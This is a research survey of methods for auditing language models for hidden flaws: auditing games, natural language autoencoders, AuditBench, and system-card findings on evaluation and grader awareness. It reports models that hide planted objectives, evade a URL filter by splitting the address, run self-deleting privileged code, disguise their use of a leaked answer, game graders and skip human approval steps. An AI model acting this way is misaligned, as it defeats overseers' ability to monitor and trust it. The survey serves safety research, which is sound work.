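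Paulo and Belrose's experiment serves as a control for auditors who train a separate dictionary on each version of a model, because it compares dictionaries trained on the same model. By their rule, 58% of the Pythia features and 70% of the Llama features had no match. An auditor who took unmatched features as evidence of an update would find thousands of differences between identical models.

An auditor needs to know how many differences to expect from harmless retraining. Suppose a developer repeats the old version's post-training with a new random seed, and a comparison with the original flags 40 features. If comparing the original with the actual update flags 50, most of them may be ordinary variation, but 400 would give the auditor much better reason to investigate.

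### Changes in computation or only in representation

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left open whether the features they extracted reflect real differences in how two models process information or more superficial differences in how they represent it. If fine-tuning rotated the direction of a praise feature by 60 degrees and adjusted the later layers to match, the original and fine-tuned models would behave identically, but comparing their activations would show a large change.

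The patching test could mislead an auditor in the same way. The chat model's later layers would process the base model's old direction incorrectly, creating a KL gap that a good dictionary would recover. The auditor could recognize this case by comparing the outputs of the two complete models, which would be the same. The problem is harder to recognize when the outputs differ, because the gap may then combine real changes in behavior with changes in direction that the later layers would normally cancel out.

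## Finding a flaw without knowing what to look for

An auditor who suspects a flaw such as sycophancy can test for it with a set of prompts or a probe, but neither helps with a flaw that nobody has thought of. Reading the list of a model's active features is promising mainly because it might include something unexpected, such as a feature about pleasing a grader that fires while the model writes a recipe.

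Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can find a flaw without knowing what to look for. One team trains a flaw into a model without telling the other teams what it is. The other teams investigate the model, and the first team grades their answers. The auditors usually know that the model has a flaw, which makes the game easier than a real audit.

### The game with a hidden objective

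Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that much later work builds on. The game concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training in imitation of human judgment. To plant the flaw, one team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a high score for containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited errors outside this set, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The team also trained it never to admit its reasons.

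Four teams investigated, with different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open-ended searching, each team received one of the odd behaviors and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams that could examine a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no training data, failed. The successful teams had all found the few documents about reward models' errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

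Ordinary questioning produced some strong clues. Auditors wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. When they started the answer with a hidden scratchpad and a reminder of what not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

On the fastest team, one researcher found the flaw in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that fired on the documents about reward models. Finding these documents didn't require access to the network, because the sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems that misbehave. When Anthropic searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the sentence, it found the documents just as well.

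Features were more useful when the auditor started from an odd behavior. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe turns up only more recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside the cooking features, and turning them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

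The game does not show how much the features contributed to the three successes, because the same teams also had the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real flaw may not be traceable to a small set of documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a replication of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

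### How a natural language autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of its fixed list of features, and someone still has to label them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

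1. The verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a vector of the same length as the activation.

If the explanation contains what matters about the activation, the reconstructor should be able to recover most of it. With $x$ for the activation, $z$ for an explanation that the verbalizer $V$ writes, and $R(z)$ for the reconstruction, training minimizes

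$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(x)}\left[\lVert x - R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The two models train together. Each step adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its output closer to the original activation. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to a lower reconstruction error. Suppose it writes two explanations for an activation from the omelette recipe. One mentions only cooking and leads to an error of 0.20, while the other also mentions a grader's preferences and leads to an error of 0.15. Training makes explanations like the second more likely. If always guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.50, the second explanation accounts for $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 70\%$ of the variance.

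At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began by training both models on activations paired with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text. This typically brought the explained variance to 30–40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60–80%.

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

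A more serious fault is that NLAs invent details. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Invented claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but cannot check a claim about what the model was planning or suspecting in the same way. The researchers treat explanations as leads and try to confirm them by other methods.

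### Playing the game without the training data

To test whether NLAs could replace access to the training data, the researchers gave a version of the 2025 model to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in earlier experiments had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. This time, the researchers trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text without those documents.

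In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data found its hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, whether they used only black-box questioning or other interpretability tools as well. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and read in the output that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models.

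The NLA's advantage depended on what else the agents could use. When they could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the post-training part and missed the documents, and in that case the NLA helped. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these settings.

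Two choices favored the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model errors. An NLA at a later layer mentioned specific odd behaviors but not reward models, so an auditor without that earlier work might have picked the wrong layer. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The old rules were built around finding documents, so this was reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found, and mainly helped explain behaviors the agents had already noticed.

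### AuditBench

Results from one flawed model may not apply to others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviors such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes its tests by hardcoding the answers. Each behavior comes in four versions. The researchers planted it with either example conversations or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model to conceal it, either by imitating answers that reveal nothing or by a stricter method that also penalizes confessions.

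An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them matched. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
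| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. The first, text completion, has the model continue raw text with no user or assistant roles. The second has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The third uses another language model to write many varied prompts and returns all the results. One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the model wrote the user's turn, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped with this behavior.

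The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the Logit Lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. These tools worked best on models that had behaviors planted through documents and the weaker training against confessing them. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models with the stricter training against confessing, agents with white-box tools scored three to four percentage points lower than agents with chat alone.

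Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in individual cases. With one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs out of 16 from 1 to 8. Two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens did not include the helper's work. The black-box tools may also have benefited from the way the researchers planted the behaviors. Text completion did especially well on models that had learned their behavior from documents. Such models are likely to reproduce what they were trained on when they continue a document.

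### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

Some tools that revealed relevant evidence did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three likely reasons for it.

Agents often neglected a tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The same techniques worked far better when the helper model supplied varied inputs.

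Some tools also produced misleading evidence. Steering toward honesty often made models confess to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and agents spent their time investigating those confessions. An unreliable tool can therefore make an auditor perform worse than having no tool.

Even with accurate evidence, someone has to form the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check whether the model was writing code just to pass particular tests. Someone who already knew the flaw would probably have rated the tool as informative.

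AuditBench did not test comparisons with the original model, though a developer checking a new version would have access to that model. Comparing the two models can make the task much easier, as it did in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for agents that had averaged activation differences.

### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because they usually come from narrow training, which leaves clearer traces than the broad training of a real release. These traces can even mask the effects of other training. The activation-difference agents did about as well when the comparison included all of chat training as when it covered only the planted flaw.

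In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects whether auditing agents can identify it. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models from two families, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. Agents using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in "student" models, which had learned it from a directly trained model's ordinary answers. When the researchers worked the quirk into a full stage of the model's original post-training, the agents identified it 10.8% of the time.

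These results support the objection, but the obvious remedy, mixing unrelated data into the training, was unreliable. It clearly reduced the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, increased it in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of planting methods also changed with the quirk, the interpretability tool and the model family. The success rate on one set of planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to the success rate on another set, let alone on a real model.

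In most of the models in the main analysis, an investigator who read only ordinary answers to unrelated questions learned almost nothing about the quirk. The white-box tools did better on these models, but the test did not compare them fairly with good questioning. For example, an auditor who asked for dinner suggestions would soon have noticed that many of them were Italian.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reply in *How to train your model organism* that more realistic models can be easier to interpret. Narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, which can either hide a flaw or expose it. They used a gentler method to retrain 80 models with planted flaws, and the Logit Lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability.

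They then built 163 models with biases in medical reasoning. They found that racially biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, while gender-biased models that kept more of their conversational quality revealed less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that greater realism does not always make a flaw harder to find.

In the same study, all three white-box tools helped find the racial bias, but steering toward honesty made the age bias harder to find. Black-box auditing worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. This agrees with *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that controls whether a model explains its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. The case for white-box tools is therefore strongest for models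 that don't explain their decisions or that explain them falsely.

### Flaws that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behavior that had arisen naturally. In one example, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model.

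Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behavior substantially. Some agents could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models. For Gemma, accuracy changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

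The researchers suggest a reason for the difference from auditing games. A planted flaw often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong, such as reward models in a recipe. The cause of a natural behavior is usually a detail of the prompt, which an auditor would expect to find in the activations anyway. The tools usually described both the detail and the behavior, but the NLA explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

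This is strong evidence against using these tools alone to explain behavior, but it is less informative about using them to discover flaws. The agents were explaining behavior that had already been noticed, and they could not use steering because it would have come close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability may still help flag odd cases in a large collection of conversations.

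However, their own method of finding behaviors was entirely black-box. Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 responses to each prompt, flagged anything unexpected, and edited the prompt to find the cause. Starting from 4,714 prompts, this produced about 1,400 investigations of Gemma for the test, at roughly $2 each. The method ignored behaviors that appeared in fewer than 30% of responses, and it can't find a flaw that none of the prompts trigger.

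The researchers also questioned how often NLAs suggest a cause that nobody would have guessed. They described four odd behaviors that an NLA had helped explain, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. For each behavior, the first three guesses included the cause in at least 60% of attempts. So once someone has noticed a behavior, it may be harder to work out which of several plausible explanations is right than to think of them.

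A pre-release audit must also be able to conclude that a model has no serious flaw. AuditBench can't measure this, because every model in it has a hidden behavior and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a blind game from January 2026, Anthropic included two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither harmless one. But Anthropic had not trained the three to hide their sabotage, and two harmless models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would raise a false alarm.

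## What internal analysis has found in models about to be released

Examiners of a model about to be released have no list of known flaws to check their findings against, as they would in an auditing game, so nobody can say afterwards how many flaws they missed. Since September 2025, Anthropic has published findings from internal analysis of its own models in the system cards for new versions of Claude. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can make it behave better in tests than in use.

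### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the features for fake content

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. They then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on the same text and ranked the features by how much their average activation changed between the two, as OpenAI had done to find the toxic persona feature.

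Some of the text came from honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before a compliance check. The features that rose most on these scenarios included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of the four sets. For one of those two sets, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise.

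The researchers had to pick these features out of lists with many uninformative ones. On the first set, the top ten also included features for word fragments, colons in structured data and JavaScript code. On ordinary chat questions, the biggest changes mostly concerned conversation formatting.

On a sycophancy test, several features for factual explanation rose, which Anthropic connected with the model becoming less sycophantic. But the second-highest feature on the same list was labeled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses", which an auditor worried about flattery could have taken as a warning. Without the behavioral tests Anthropic already had, which showed that sycophancy had fallen, the list could have supported either conclusion.

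Anthropic also compared the models' outputs, using a technique called logit diff amplification. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token. For each token, the researchers combined the scores of the new and old models:

$$\ell^{\text{amplified}} = \ell^{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell^{\text{new}} - \ell^{\text{old}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the result is the new model, and a positive $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever has changed. Suppose only two next words are possible, and training has raised the probability of one from 10% to 20%. Setting $\alpha = 1$ raises it further, to 36%. Amplification can therefore bring out a behavior too rare to appear in a modest number of ordinary samples.

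The amplified Sonnet 4.5 said more often, and often earlier, that a scenario looked like a test. It also became blunter, sometimes offering a "reality check" when a user got a fact wrong. Anthropic took this as a hint that reducing sycophancy further could make the model rude. The technique requires the logits of both models but no dictionary, so an auditor with gray-box access could use it too.

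### Suppressing evaluation awareness

The rise in features for fake content did not show whether those features affected behavior, so the researchers steered the model against 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. The other four were contrastive vectors, which researchers make by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a similar prompt that differs in a single idea. In one pair, one prompt described an AI in a simulated test and the other described an AI in a conversation.

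| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved after suppression (highest rate) | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that had shared its company's techniques with students and now had a chance to delete the files unnoticed. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the testing vector, it deleted the files. This suggests that evaluation awareness can influence a response even when the model never mentions it. However, the steered model also skipped its usual written reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have damaged its ability to reason.

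As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the suspected ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the suspected ones did, and caused no misbehavior in the honeypots. This is good evidence that the suspected features did not have their effect just by disturbing the network. It is weaker evidence about the contrastive vectors, because the researchers had not standardized the vectors' lengths. Suppressing a direction could also remove ethical caution along with evaluation awareness, if the direction combines the two.

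The team also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They used the activity of four features to predict which of 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier snapshot, which misbehaved occasionally, were bad. Among responses that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance, so the features explained little of the difference between responses.

Because of these findings, Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models on some behavioral tests, but that the rest of the improvement was real, since even the steered model misbehaved no more than its predecessors. The decision to release the model under a particular set of safeguards rested on separate tests of dangerous capabilities, and the internal evidence did not change it.

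### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Until early 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, which had made a large jump in ability, the company added a 24-hour review before letting the model work as an agent on internal systems. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes about a dozen quick checks run in parallel, including an automated audit of a copy with its evaluation awareness suppressed. The reviewers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and internal use began on February 24.

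The review missed the most concerning behavior, which appeared only during monitored use. Anthropic said this was partly because many of the worst actions were rare and occurred in long working sessions, which the automated auditor could not easily imitate. It also said that only a small group had access, so the model was used on few kinds of tasks, and that the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. White-box tools do not solve this problem, because a feature for concealment can reveal a cover-up only if someone runs the model on a task where it hides something.

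### Concealment features during rule-breaking

Researchers examined the activations behind examples of bad behavior they had already found. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to run code with extra privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. The model's stated reason for the removal was to keep later file comparisons clean, which was plausible, but features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it wrote and ran the code.

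In another session, an early version of the model was supposed to avoid database records containing the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion.

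The sparse autoencoder features were most useful for separating the accident from what followed, because the search looked the same either way. They were less necessary for catching the cover-up. The model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", and in the first session it had called its own plan "sneaky". A careful reader of the transcripts could have found both problems without the features. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

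An active concealment or danger feature does not necessarily promote the bad action. In a third session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Strengthening the feature made the model stop searching, often with an explicit refusal. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the dangerous idea and a negative judgment of it. An auditor who saw this feature become more active between two versions could not tell from that alone whether the new version was more reckless or more cautious.

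Some bad behaviors, such as cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted, increased during Mythos Preview's post-training. When the researchers compared the model with its base model, they found that the same feature often had different effects on behavior before and after post-training. They also found no clear relation between how much a feature's activity had changed and what steering with it did. These results cast doubt on explaining an update by ranking features, which assumes that a feature plays roughly the same role in both versions. In some cases, the researchers had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behavior.

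During training, the researchers periodically sampled transcripts, flagged those in which concerning features were unusually active, and sometimes fixed the problems this revealed. One flagged transcript came from a faulty task that told the model to delete files without giving it a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Rewarding this workaround might have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking ability.

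### Probes on every training transcript

Anthropic monitored training much more closely for the next model in the series. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. The probes covered known concerns, including dishonesty, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded). A Claude model grouped and filtered the transcripts that scored highest on the probes, and people reviewed the worst.

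The company sometimes fixed training problems that the probes exposed, but never used probe scores as a direct training signal. If it had penalized a high dishonesty score, training could have lowered the score either by making the model more honest or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detected dishonesty. The second outcome would have left the dishonesty in place and made the probe useless for the audit. Fixing a faulty training task also changes what the model learns, but doesn't reward the model for evading the probe.

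Transcripts with high probe scores then went to an investigating agent that used a natural language autoencoder, the tool that puts an activation into words. The agent looked for places where the readouts differed from the model's stated reasoning. In one audit session, the rules forbade direct internet access and a filter had blocked Mythos 5's first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, but it then split a web address into pieces to get past the filter. The readouts included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

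In another session, the model stopped what was meant to be an exhaustive literature search after one query. The readouts contained references to running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. This suggested that it stopped because of a supposed token shortage, which appeared in neither the instructions nor the answer. A developer could test this explanation by changing the displayed budget.

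A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a case in which the model found the finished solution to a coding task in the project's history and used it without telling the user. A probe's name, like a feature's label, is therefore only a rough guide to what it will detect.

### The invented image description

In one case from the Mythos 5 audit, readouts added information that the transcript didn't contain. A user asked about an image, but the conversation held only a placeholder for it. Mythos 5 described the missing image in detail and gave no sign of confusion. It was not using its extended reasoning mode, so there was no written reasoning to check. Readouts from the tokens of its answer repeatedly described the content as fabricated.

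The repetition makes it more likely that the activations contained this information, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several tokens were more reliable. But anyone who reads a placeholder followed by a detailed description can work out that the description is invented. The activations might therefore represent only this fact about the text already written, which would not show that the model invented the description deliberately. Researchers could check by presenting the same conversation to the model as someone else's and asking an unrelated question about it. If the readouts still mentioned fabrication, the original readouts would be weak evidence of intent.

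Anthropic reported no steering experiment for this case, so it also remains open whether the internal representation caused the behavior. Anthropic cautioned that a readout alone indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

The behavior matters to users whatever the readouts mean, and a developer could measure it with a black-box test by sending many placeholders and counting the invented descriptions. The readouts are more useful for choosing a repair. If the model failed to detect that the image was missing, the developer could train it to recognize missing input. If it detected this and invented a description anyway, training would need to reward responses that state there was no image. The evidence favors the second repair, but not strongly enough to choose it without testing both.

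### Grader awareness in training

During training, a model can also learn to recognize that its work will be scored, which Anthropic calls grader awareness. In an early example, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to true. The readouts described the variable as a signal to potential checkers, although the model's text never mentioned grading.

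The researchers measured how common grader awareness was in a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final model in important ways, so the results may not carry over. They took 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, produced a readout for each token, and had Claude judge whether the model merely expected a grader or was trying to exploit it. Both kinds of awareness were more common in training tasks that the team had separately classified as easier to exploit, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only in those tasks. Results from contrastive vectors broadly matched the readouts. Sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness, possibly because the dictionary lacked the relevant features or the labels did not describe them well.

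Internal analysis found that grader awareness rose during training in the tasks that were easier to exploit. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning also detected a rise, but flagged far fewer transcripts. This is one of the clearer cases where internal analysis found something widespread that rarely appeared in the model's text.

Grader awareness seems to have had only minor effects. When the researchers suppressed it, the model less often flagged small decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward from graders that judged its behavior, which suggests it had learned these habits because those graders rewarded them. Its solutions changed little, and the researchers saw no marked increase in misaligned behavior.

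Grader awareness was also low in transcripts of real internal use, so habits that depended on it might appear less often outside training. To investigate, the team rewrote some training prompts to look like real requests. The habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so it cannot fully explain the change. Anthropic did not change the training process in direct response to concerns about grader awareness, but the finding gave it a reason to keep monitoring for habits learned in training that do not carry over to real use.

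### Three measures of evaluation awareness

In one test, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. It called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behavior for the evaluation. Cases like this are easy to count because the model states its suspicion, but a count misses any suspicion it does not state. Anthropic reported that stated suspicions were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, than in earlier models.

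For Mythos 5, the researchers compared three other measures. They scored activations with contrastive vectors, counted the tokens whose readouts mentioned a test, and asked the model at the end of each conversation how likely the conversation was to be artificial. All three measures distinguished test scenarios from real use and were higher for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, so they are probably measuring something real.

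However, the three measures agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed the most awareness. In scenarios built from real coding sessions, the vectors gave scores similar to those for real use, while the readouts and the follow-up question indicated much more suspicion. The measures may be detecting different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy. An auditor who used only the contrastive vectors could have concluded that these scenarios were realistic enough.

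Some of this awareness may be impossible to remove. A model that finds an unguarded chance to steal its own weights has good reason to suspect a test, and might be just as suspicious if the chance were real. If so, its behavior in the test would still represent how it would behave in the real situation. Anthropic could not check this because it lacked real transcripts with comparable stakes.

The researchers then suppressed three contrastive vectors in 200 audit scenarios, chosen to include many where the model tended to mention a test. One vector came from prompts about an AI that behaves differently when observed. Suppressing it clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behavior. In particular, the model more often accepted claims of authorization it could not verify and bypassed steps that required human approval. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent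 effects.

The controls make this result harder to interpret than the one for Sonnet 4.5. The team also steered with five vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Their effects on misaligned behavior were comparable to the main vector's or smaller, so some of the increase may come from steering itself. The drop in mentions of testing is more convincing, because the control vectors did not consistently raise or lower them.

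The results also can't show whether Mythos 5 depended on evaluation awareness more or less than Mythos Preview did. In the earlier experiment on Mythos Preview, suppressing such vectors moderately increased misbehavior, mainly cooperation with misuse. But the researchers steered that model at ten times the strength used on Mythos 5, and in different scenarios.

In the transcripts that changed most, the steered Mythos 5 often identified a concern in its written reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may help the model act on concerns more than it helps the model notice them. If so, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could still catch some of the bad behavior that appears when the model doesn't suspect a test.

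These experiments were one of several reasons Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect major problems. Others included realistic data from internal use and earlier models having behaved in use much as the tests predicted. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, correcting a summary that had first called it low. The internal evidence supported that rating, but if the suppression experiment had come out differently, it would have been hard to say how the rating should change.

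### Ten patterns in Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a more organized account of what the readouts revealed. An investigating agent examined transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. Claude grouped the agent's findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. Each pattern received a rating on a five-point scale for how much the readouts revealed about the model's motives, so a high rating does not mean that the behavior was common or severe.

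The ten published patterns include leaving out a caveat that the model represents as important, acting as if the user had given an approval that never came, and deciding on a harmful action before appearing to reason about it. In another case of invention, the model reported that one of its two game strategies "wins decisively" in its runs, although the coding session had no tool for running code. The readouts described a made-up experiment, but a user could have caught this without them by noticing that the tool was missing.

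Two of the patterns suggest that recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. In one, the model's activations indicated that it represented the situation as fake and as a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied. In the other, the model seemed to recognize that an opportunity for an unauthorized action was artificial, and it took the action anyway. Perhaps the model treats the consequences as unreal in such cases. Discounting only the good results whenever a model suspects a test would miss this effect.

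The analysis cannot show how common any pattern is in ordinary use, because it started from flagged transcripts. The activations also came from an early snapshot rather than the released model. Anthropic considered the patterns consistent with earlier models and saw no sign of a significant misalignment problem. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low at this point because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of the readouts.

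### Comparing readout scores between versions

An auditor may also want to know whether each new version recognizes tests more often than the last. Anthropic saw no evidence of a dramatic increase in Mythos 5, and in Anthropic's behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 mentioned tests about as often as earlier models did. An auditor could use readouts to compare versions without relying on what the model writes. As a made-up example, suppose a judge scores the readouts from each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and 30% of transcripts score 6 or higher in the old version, compared with 40% in the new one.

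If both versions were given the same scenarios and scored the same way, these figures would be some evidence that the new version recognized tests more often. The size of the increase would be harder to interpret, because a cutoff can turn a small shift in scores into a noticeable difference. If 10 of 100 transcripts moved from a score of 5 to 6 and nothing else changed, the share scoring at least 6 would rise from 30% to 40%, but the average score would rise by only 0.1.

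The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depends on whether it is counted by turn, conversation or investigation. In one audit of Mythos Preview, readouts revealed evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, excluding ambiguous cases. The same audit found unspoken awareness in about 29% of conversations and in most full investigations, each of which contains several conversations. Longer conversations give the model more chances to show suspicion, so a version that talks for longer could score higher without being more suspicious at any given moment.

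The tool can also change between versions, because each model needs its own natural language autoencoder. If one verbalizer produces text about tests more readily than another, the scores will differ even if the two models have the same level of evaluation awareness. Readouts from real use provide a baseline for checking this. In Mythos Preview's internal coding sessions, they showed evaluation awareness in only about 0.3% of turns. A similar baseline for every version would help show whether a difference in scores comes from the model or its autoencoder.

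Awareness scores also don't measure how awareness affects behavior, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust the other test results. After its awareness was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 showed no increase in misbehavior in one set of scenarios and a clear increase in another, so a higher awareness score is not a measure of how much the audit overstates good behavior. Suppressing awareness in both the old and new versions, at the same strength and with unrelated vectors as controls, would estimate this directly.

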